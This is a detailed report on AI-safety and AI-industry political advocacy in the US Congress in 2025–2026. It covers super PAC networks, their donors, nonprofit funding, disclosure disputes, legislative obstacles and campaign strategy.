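# AI safety advocacy in the US Congress: super PACs, think tanks, fellowships and lobbying

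## The groups, the laws they work under and what they want from Congress

The organisations that advocate for AI safety in the US Congress believe advanced AI poses serious, perhaps catastrophic, risks and want federal law to address them. They publish research and draft bills, pay for specialists to work in congressional offices, lobby members and their staff, and campaign for public support. They have recently begun to spend heavily on elections, as has an opposing network that wants lighter regulation and is backed mainly by investors and executives in the AI industry.

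As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, but some states have passed AI laws. The two sides are therefore arguing about what a first federal law should require of AI companies and whether it should override existing state laws.

### The two programmes

The pro-regulation groups, among them Public First Action, Guardrails Alliance and Encode, want binding rules for the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their first priority is transparency rules that would require developers to publish their plans for handling severe risks and tell the government about serious incidents. New York already has such a law, the RAISE Act, which requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes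 AI*. Many of the groups also want testing by government or independent auditors, and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The groups want states to stay free to legislate, but Public First Action "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", so it would presumably consider a deal that included such safeguards.

The light-regulation groups, chiefly Leading the Future and Build American AI, want a single national framework and fewer constraints on developers. Leading the Future's stated mission is to fight policies that "stifle innovation" or help China pull ahead in AI. Trade associations make a more practical case. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel on 1 December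 that states might each define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. The Trump administration takes a similar position in the four-page framework it sent to Congress in March 2026. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time, and What Comes Next*, the administration favours national uniformity, prefers existing agencies to a new AI regulator, and is sceptical of prescriptive rules.

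The complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws is a good argument for uniformity but not, by itself, for light rules, since a strict national law would also end the patchwork. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made roughly this argument on the same panel, saying that Congress should find the strongest protections the states have written and match them.

Much of the dispute is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law can bar states from regulating a subject at all, for a few years or permanently, or it can set a minimum standard that overrides weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in place. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws. But the executive branch cannot preempt state law without Congress, according to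 Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), so the order also requested a legislative proposal.

One bill can combine the two programmes. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would make the largest frontier developers publish safety plans and submit to outside audits. In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI systems, though they could still regulate how people use them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In November Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

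### Four legal forms

What a group may do for its programme depends on the legal form it takes, and larger operations usually combine several. The rules for election money date mostly from 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC* the Supreme Court let corporations and unions pay for independent expenditures, meaning messages that expressly support or oppose a candidate and that the spender has not coordinated with the campaign. Two months later a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that government may not cap gifts to groups that make only such expenditures, although it may still require them to register and report, as the FEC (2010) summarised the ruling. The product of the two decisions was the super PAC. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which regulates federal campaign money. A PAC is a political action committee.)

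*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) sets out the tax rules for charities and advocacy organisations. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) gives the limits for PACs, and the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* gives the $200 threshold for naming donors.

| Form | What it may do | What it must disclose | How money moves |
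|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity, the usual form of a think tank | Research and education; a limited amount of lobbying; no election campaigning at all | A public annual return. Donors' names go to the tax authority, which keeps them private unless the charity is a private foundation | Donors can deduct their gifts from tax. It may fund a 501(c)(4), but the gift can count as lobbying. It may not fund a PAC |
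| 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation | Unlimited lobbying in line with its purpose; election work, if that is not its primary activity | A public annual return without donors' names. It reports independent expenditures to the FEC and names some donors there | It takes gifts of any size, and may pass money to a super PAC |
| Ordinary PAC | Give to candidates, up to $5,000 per election (some PACs, $3,500) | Every donor of more than $200 a year | Up to $5,000 a year from an individual; nothing from a corporation's own treasury |
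| Super PAC | Unlimited independent expenditures; no gifts to candidates or parties and no coordination with them | Every donor of more than $200 a year | Gifts of any size, including from corporations, unions and 501(c)(4)s |

Hybrid PACs combine the last two forms, with one bank account for limited contributions to candidates and another for unlimited independent spending.

Charities can lobby, within limits. By default, lobbying may be "no substantial part" of what a charity does, which has no fixed numerical threshold. A charity can instead choose a numerical test, which the IRS, the federal tax authority, describes in *Measuring lobbying activity*. Under this test, it may spend on lobbying an amount equal to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of everything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million.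 A think tank that spends $10 million a year on its exempt purposes may therefore spend $650,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, $162,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators (Political Law Briefing white paper, 2026). A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that habitually spends more than one and a half times the limit loses its tax exemption. Private foundations cannot choose the numerical test, and they owe a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure.

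Much work that affects legislation also falls outside the definition of lobbying. Chung lists nonpartisan analysis, testimony that a committee has officially requested, and discussion of broad social issues that doesn't address specific bills. A think tank can publish a study of how audits of frontier models might work and testify about it at a committee's official request without using any of its lobbying allowance. But urging the public to react to a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

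Donors to a 501(c)(4) organisation can often stay anonymous if they give for general purposes. An organisation of this kind that spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures must report them to the FEC and name certain donors who gave over $200. For years the FEC applied this only to people who had paid for a particular expenditure, so hardly any donors were named. An appeals court rejected that reading in August 2020 (FEC, *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW*, 2020), and the duty now covers gifts "earmarked for political purposes". The court declined to say exactly what that phrase covers, and three commissioners, Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor (2022), observed that neither the statute nor the regulations define it.

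A 501(c)(4) can legally avoid the rule in two other ways. It can give to a super PAC, whose report will then name the 501(c)(4) but not its donors. Or it can buy an issue advertisement, which praises or attacks a politician's record without urging people to vote for or against them. Federal election law covers such advertisements mainly when they are broadcast and name a candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. Political spending whose original donors stay hidden in ways like these is known as dark money. Donors can still choose to disclose their gifts, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action.

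The FEC has been unable to enforce the disclosure rules since May 2025 because it needs four of its six commissioners to act and has had too few. It still collects and publishes reports, but it cannot open investigations, issue fines or write rules, and its backlog of cases doubled in a year to 307, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*. Disclosure therefore depended largely on voluntary compliance throughout the 2026 campaign. On 1 December a Senate committee advanced two nominees to the full Senate, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). If both join the two sitting commissioners, the agency will have exactly four members. Opening an investigation takes four votes, so any one member could block it.

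The Supreme Court loosened campaign finance rules again on 30 June 2026, when it struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Super PACs and 501(c)(4)s that make independent expenditures still may not coordinate with candidates, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 sets separate disclosure rules for lobbying. Companies, charities and advocacy organisations must all register with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate if their employees lobby Congress beyond a minimum of time and money. Every quarter they must report roughly what they spent on lobbying and which bills and issues they worked on. They do not have to identify the members or staff their lobbyists met, or say which side of a bill the lobbyists were on.

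### How a bill passes, and why blocking is easier

A bill normally goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills die there without a vote. A bill that leaves committee needs a majority in the House of Representatives. In the Senate it needs, in practice, 60 of 100 votes, because ending debate takes that many. Both chambers have to pass the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

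The DISCLOSE Act of 2010 shows how hard it is to get the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. The bill would have required disclosure of more of the donors behind election spending. It passed the House by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate vote to end debate was 57 to 41, three short of the threshold. A second attempt in September failed by one vote, at 59 to 39. Later versions have been introduced in Congress after Congress, and none has become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025).

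Suppose a bill had a 70% chance of surviving each of five stages: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then the president's desk. If the stages were independent, its overall chance would be about 17%. They aren't independent, since a bill that party leaders badly want tends to clear all of them. Even so, opponents need to win at only one stage, perhaps by persuading a single committee chair to do nothing.

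The 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers but did not remove these obstacles. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they can pass bills in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they will still need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto by President Trump.

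One way round this is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Members seldom vote down the whole bill because they dislike one clause, so the main fight is over what goes into it. Another option is a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, but its provisions must concern spending or revenue. Advocates of preemption tried both routes in 2025 and failed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" (Broadband Breakfast, *Scalise*, 2025). A year later, supporters of stricter chip export controls are trying to get them into the new defence bill.

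Inaction in Congress only partly favours the light-regulation side, which is happy to see safety bills die. Developers escape new federal duties, but state laws stay in force and the states keep writing more. Preempting those laws requires an act of Congress, as mandatory testing does. Each side can therefore block what it fears most but has trouble enacting what it most wants, which is the best explanation for why bills like Obernolte and Trahan's try to trade one side's goal for the other's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the 2025 freeze on state laws was that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

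### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government, begins work.
- 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Congress holds its first prominent hearings on the technology.
- 2024: Encode and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm back a California safety bill, which Andreessen Horowitz opposes and the governor vetoes.
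- July 2025: The Senate removes a freeze on state AI laws from the budget bill.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- November 2025: Public First launches in opposition to it. Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: Anthropic announces its gift to Public First Action.
- March 2026: The White House sends Congress its legislative framework.
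- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan publish their draft.
- November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- December 2026: Chip export controls are in play as Congress works on the annual defence bill.

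## How the super PAC networks are built and who pays for them

The two largest AI networks in the 2026 congressional elections, Leading the Future and Public First, each have a super PAC for Democratic races, another for Republican races and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Leading the Future collects its election money in a super PAC, which has to name its donors, and also funds a nonprofit. Public First instead collects most of its money in a nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors, and passes some of that money to its super PACs.

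### The parts and the people who run them

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025. Zac Moffatt, who founded the Republican digital firm Targeted Victory, runs it with Josh Vlasto, a former press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Vlasto was also the chief spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Leading the Future copies Fairshake's method, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and rewarding allies in both parties.

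The lead committee sends money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones, but buys no election advertising itself. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising only in mid-October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Nathan Leamer leads the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns.

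Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, set up the Public First network to oppose Leading the Future. Its parent organisation is their nonprofit, Public First Action. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democratic races, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the one for Republican races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. A third super PAC, also called Public First, makes no independent expenditures. It mainly collects donations from individuals and passes nearly all the money to the other two.

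Guardrails Alliance also formed to counter Leading the Future but is separate from Public First, and draws on donations from tech workers.

Meta has its own committees for state contests, with $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by Trump's longtime adviser Taylor Budowich, promotes the administration's approach to AI regulation and was expected in April 2026 to create a super PAC, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

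### The named donors

Two FEC filings list most of the large gifts on record: Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for 2025 and Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for April to June 2026. Citation Needed, which tracks political money, gives the dates of the Conway gift and the second gift from Andreessen and Horowitz. Anthropic announced its own gifts.

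| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplex AI, an entity linked to the AI search company Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, an investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
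| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
| 4 May 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Public First | $1 million |
| 8–11 June 2026 | Four Anthropic employees and one from Google DeepMind | Public First | $2.4 million |
| 21 July 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |

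Leading the Future depends on very few donors. By 14 October 2026 its lead committee had raised $75.98 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), which cites the FEC. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave about two thirds of that, and the Brockmans gave about one third. The only other named gift is $100,000 from Perplex AI, and the rest looks like bank interest. The committee seems to have received no substantial gift since February.

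The individuals who have given to the Public First super PAC are mostly Anthropic staff. Amodei and five of his employees account for about $3.15 million of its $3.9 million in individual gifts. Among the others is Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending and that the "OpenAI/a16z PAC" had motivated him in particular. (Andreessen Horowitz is known as a16z.)

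The Public First super PAC had received the five June gifts in the table by 11 June. On 12 June it sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was backing Alex Bores in a congressional primary in New York. Bores wrote an AI regulation bill in that state.

### The Brockmans and OpenAI's staff

The Brockmans had also promised Leading the Future a second $25 million. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that they had backed out, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Greg Brockman wrote in an internal message that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

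Accounts differ on why Brockman changed course. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), drawing on internal messages that Semafor published, describes a revolt by OpenAI engineers and researchers, who had warned managers that the donations hurt the company's reputation and could drive staff to competitors such as Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, instead credited progressives, who had worked to make Leading the Future "toxic" among Democrats. Both pressures may have contributed, but the staff explanation has better support because Brockman's message is about the effect on OpenAI and its people.

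OpenAI's top-donating employees had already given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while Leading the Future was spending to defeat him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*). Hardly any of this money went through the Public First super PAC, which lists only one gift from an OpenAI employee, $5,000 from Dillon Bowen.

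The withdrawal probably made little difference to the 2026 campaign, because Leading the Future's lead committee still had $23.8 million in the bank on 14 October, three weeks before the election. The donor had supplied a third of its money, so the loss matters more for what it can do after the election.

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, not on its behalf, and the filings do not list OpenAI as a donor. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before the super PAC launched, and he also advised Brockman on his political spending. Brockman has described that spending as a service to OpenAI's mission. Calling the group "OpenAI's super PAC" is inaccurate, but the company was closer to the project than "personal capacity" implies.

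Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding a super PAC to defeat candidates who support it. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on his donations, but Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, says the group wants a "strong, responsible" national framework. Brockman's and Hunt's statements are compatible with the donations if Brockman wants milder federal rules than those proposed by the candidates the super PAC opposes, but neither statement specifies which rules he would accept.

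### Promised, raised and received

Press reports often make a poor comparison between one network's own fundraising total and the other network's FEC receipts. A network's total may include gifts to its nonprofit and perhaps money that donors have only promised. A super PAC's FEC report covers money the committee has received, and outsiders can check it.

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS (2026). In its filing for the same period, the lead committee reported receipts of $50.3 million and a closing balance of $39.3 million. It had sent $5 million each to the other two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, in mid-December. Even if neither had spent anything, the three super PACs would have held only about $50 million, so the other $20 million must have been in Build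 American AI or not yet received.

Pledges probably explain part of the larger gap, between $125 million and $50 million. Andreessen and Horowitz did not give their second $25 million until February 2026, and the Brockmans never gave theirs. By April the network claimed a total of more than $140 million, while the lead committee had received $75.5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

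On the other side, the gap between what Public First Action says it has raised and what the three super PACs have received is just as wide. Carson said in April that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). At the end of June, its organisers said they had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's second gift came three weeks later and would bring the total to at least $100 million. By 30 September, the three super PACs had received only about $30 million from outside their own group.

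In July, CNBC (2026) reported that the two networks said they had raised more than $200 million in total. By the autumn, the super PACs had disclosed about $106 million of outside money in their filings. The public can therefore see roughly half of what the networks claim, and the rest is in nonprofits or, in some cases, was never paid.

Adding up the committees' filings can count the same money twice. Leading the Future had disbursed $52.2 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then spent it and reported it again. Citation Needed puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million, about $5 million more than the gifts it lists. The difference is the size of one of Leading the Future's transfers to Think Big, so that transfer was probably counted twice.

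### Following Anthropic's gift

Anthropic gave its first $20 million to Public First Action on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. When the gift was announced, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described it as support for a group backing congressional candidates. In April 2026, Transformer used the restriction to infer something about donors it could not name.

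The nonprofit Public First Action had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic. The super PACs reported receiving at least $5.5 million from the nonprofit. None of that could be Anthropic's money, because a gift to a federal super PAC is money for influencing federal elections. The $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action had not named.

The sum is correct. The transfers that Citation Needed dates to before April total $5.55 million, beginning with $50,000 on December 24, 2025. The conclusion also depends on Public First Action keeping to the restriction, and there is no evidence that it has broken it.

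Later filings have more than quadrupled the figure. These are the super PACs' receipts up to 30 September 2026, from Transformer's tracker, Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and the tracker's page on Public First:

| Super PAC | Total received | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million |
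| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million |
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | – |
| All three | $34.06 million | $24.34 million | $4.35 million |

Excluding the transfers in the last column, the three super PACs had $29.7 million of outside money, 82% of it from Public First Action.

Anthropic said in July that neither of its two gifts may be used "to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). At least $24.3 million of the election money therefore came from donors whom the public cannot identify. If the nonprofit had raised $80 million by the end of June, about $60 million of that came from donors other than Anthropic, which would easily cover the $24.3 million.

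Anthropic therefore does not directly fund the Public First super PACs, although many accounts of the network imply that it does. Its employees, including Amodei, have given the super PACs about $3.4 million under their own names, or about 11% of the outside money. Employees may also be among the nonprofit's unnamed donors, but outsiders cannot tell.

However, the restriction is weaker in practice than it sounds, because money is fungible. Suppose a nonprofit has $25 million from ordinary donors and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $5 million on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education alone, the nonprofit can move up to $20 million of the ordinary donors' money into elections without breaking any promise. Whether Public First Action did this depends on what it would have spent otherwise. The super PACs received $5.5 million of the $5.55 million between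 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. This timing suggests that the gift may have freed money for elections, but the first congressional primaries, in early March, would explain it equally well.

The restriction also allows some political advertising. NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying* points out that Public First Action can still run issue advertisements. Anthropic's money can presumably pay for those that do not try to affect a race. It is hard to tell whether an advertisement is trying to do so when it praises a politician who is running for office.

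### Complaints about disclosure

Transformer mainly criticizes Public First Action for being inconsistent. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and wants developers to tell the public about their risks, but it keeps its donors secret. It also accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims. When Transformer published its criticism, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) passing money to super PACs, while Leading the Future disclosed all of its super PAC's funders.

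Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as is its general policy. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was amplifying the public's demand for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". That is a reason to raise money, but it doesn't justify concealing the source. Cohen, who had chosen to give openly, defended the practice more directly, saying that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Transformer accepts that the practice is common in Washington.

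It also grants that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes. Safety disclosures help people judge whether an AI system is dangerous, while donor disclosures help them see who is trying to influence their vote, so someone could consistently want the first and care less about the second. Some donors may also have a good reason to stay anonymous, such as working for a company whose president funds the other network. But the public can't tell how much of the $24.3 million comes from such donors and how much from, say, a few very rich people with business interests of their own. Leading the Future has the better record on disclosing who funds its election spending.

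Build American AI takes money from Leading the Future and almost certainly from other donors it does not name, according to Transformer. This money appears to pay for issue campaigns, not the network's independent expenditures.

Leading the Future has also drawn criticism for a gift it did disclose, $100,000 from Perplex AI. Perplex AI is technically a separate entity from Perplexity, a government contractor that federal law bars from spending on elections. The gift is a tiny part of the network's money and may well be lawful if the separation is real. But a voter who looked up the donors would find an unfamiliar name instead of Perplexity's.

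In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that favours stricter campaign finance rules, filed a more serious complaint with the FEC about where Leading the Future's money goes. The group alleged that the network's super PACs were evading disclosure rules by routing payments through shell companies, which are firms with little or no business of their own. American Mission used one called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big used Lantern Production Consultants.

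A super PAC must report who funds it and whom it pays. If it pays a new company, which then pays the people who make the advertisements and buy the airtime, the report lists only the new company, not who did the work or what each firm earned. This makes it harder to detect banned coordination, since one sign of it is a consultant who works for both a super PAC and the candidate it supports.

Leading the Future's network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed counts $37.3 million in independent expenditures by the network, so most of its election spending may have gone through these corporations. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. The allegation remains unproven, and the FEC still has too few commissioners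 to investigate it.

Building the Future did not legally have to disclose a full list of its donors until after the election. It had received no money by 30 September but had spent $2.5 million by 1 December, all of it supporting one Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's tracker. The last regular report before the election covered the period up to 14 October, about when the committee started advertising. Voters could guess from its affiliation that the usual backers were paying.

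In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups. It puts Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, and argues that a small group with a financial stake in the rules is drowning out everyone else. It wants fuller disclosure and tougher enforcement of the coordination ban, but does not think better disclosure would be enough and ultimately wants to end unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires.

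The report describes the gifts as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates, which does not fit the $40 million that Anthropic barred from use in elections. Its broader objection still applies to both networks. Public First's donors can say, as Cohen did, that they are trying to offset the industry's money, but they are doing so by adding more large gifts to the election, most of them from donors the group will not name.

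## How the networks choose races and what their advertisements say

Leading the Future and Public First spent heavily in party primaries, often for seats that one party was almost certain to win in November. Most of their advertisements did not mention AI. Leading the Future mainly supported candidates, but it opposed one, Alex Bores of New York. The two sides spent about $27 million on his primary.

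### Picking a race and an affiliate

Campaign spending can have more effect in a primary than in a general election because far fewer people vote, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* points out. If 60,000 people vote in a district's primary and 300,000 in its general election, a $600,000 advertising budget comes to $10 per voter in the primary and $2 in the general election. Primary voters also can't choose by party label, so advertising can more easily change their minds. When many candidates run, a third of the vote may be enough to win. If the district is safe for one party, the winner of that party's primary will almost certainly go to Congress and may stay for decades.

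In Texas, retirements and new district maps opened several such seats in 2026. American Mission, Leading the Future's super PAC for Republican races, spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, and both won their nominations, according to The Texas Tribune. It paid for nearly half of all advertising for Gober. In a Lubbock-based seat, it waited until the runoff, then spent $579,000 on Tom Sell, who had won 40% of the first-round vote, more than double any rival's share. Backing such a clear favourite probably does little to change who wins, but it may earn his goodwill and it improves the super PAC's record.

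In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) counted Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, among three Leading the Future candidates who were all but guaranteed to reach Congress. But she lost in November, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

Both networks look for candidates who already agree with them. Public First Action sends candidates a questionnaire on transparency, child safety, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between state and federal rules, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. Leading the Future does not require AI expertise. Gober's website promised "America's AI dominance", but he had little record on the subject, according to Scola's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

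Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits". He added that new members may have little influence, since much depends on which party has the majority and which committees they join. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, thinks even politicians who received nothing will listen to the industry, and may fear angering it, because they expect it to spend again.

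In each race, a network works through the affiliate that matches the party. American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior", while its Democratic counterpart, Think Big, attacked Bores for supposedly helping President Trump's deportations. Public First does much the same. Its Democratic super PAC warned Manhattan voters about "right-wing billionaires" in the same month that Public First Action praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, for a bill called the TRUMP America AI Act.

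### Why the advertisements seldom mention AI

Campaign consultants usually poll a district's voters on what they care about before buying airtime. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Gober's advertisement promised lower everyday costs. It came closest to mentioning AI in a line about technology investment in Texas that would help to "defeat China".

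One reason is that the industry's position is unpopular. In a Pew survey cited by the Los Angeles Times, 58% of adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). An advertisement for lighter rules would remind most viewers that they disagree with the industry.

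The other reason, which applies to both networks, is that many people who want AI regulated do not vote on it. Rogelberg reports that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. A super PAC that wants to elect a supporter of AI safety may therefore do better with an advertisement about prices or crime. Voters' priorities may have changed during the campaign. In November, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, though the question combined AI policy with local anger about construction.

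The networks buy television and digital advertisements, text messages and mail. By the summer, money linked to Leading the Future had paid for such advertising and messages in 36 House and Senate races, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Voters usually see only a committee's name, such as American Mission or Defending Our Values, which does not suggest an interest in AI.

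Guardrails Alliance, the smaller pro-regulation super PAC, can't match the industry's spending, so it tells voters who is paying for the other side's advertisements. Adam Green, a board member of its sister nonprofit, told Wimbish that the aim was to turn the industry's volume "from an asset to a liability". He compared the industry's spending with Elon Musk's spending on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, which he said had motivated people to vote against Musk's side.

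After an election, the networks publicise their wins. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that by early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one, the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. These records are weak evidence that the advertisements worked. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win anyway.

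### Protect Our Future and Fairshake

Donors concerned about catastrophic risks had already tried spending on primaries in 2022. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent about $24 million in Democratic primaries to elect people who would take pandemic prevention seriously. At least $7 million of that went to a new House district in Oregon to support Carrick Flynn, a policy researcher who had never held office. He lost. The spending evidently could not make up for his lack of a local following, and it became an issue in the race. The group also backed established politicians, including Representatives Shontel Brown and Lucy McBath, both of whom won.

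An opponent accused Protect Our Future of illegally coordinating with Flynn, which the group denied. The two were suspected of "red-boxing", in which a campaign puts the messages it wants in a marked box on its public website and a super PAC copies them into advertisements, so neither needs to speak to the other privately.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copies, had more success. It and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 where they spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost. They then spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency who chaired the banking committee. The advertisements focused on issues voters already cared about and did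 not mention cryptocurrency.

This kind of spending is meant to deter other politicians. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill might weigh its benefits against the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do. No super PAC can afford to attack hundreds of legislators, but one expensive defeat can make all of them think an attack is more likely and more damaging. This can happen even if the attack didn't cause the defeat. Brown, a Democrat in a heavily Republican state, might have lost even without Fairshake's spending against him, but legislators still saw a powerful opponent of the industry lose his seat.

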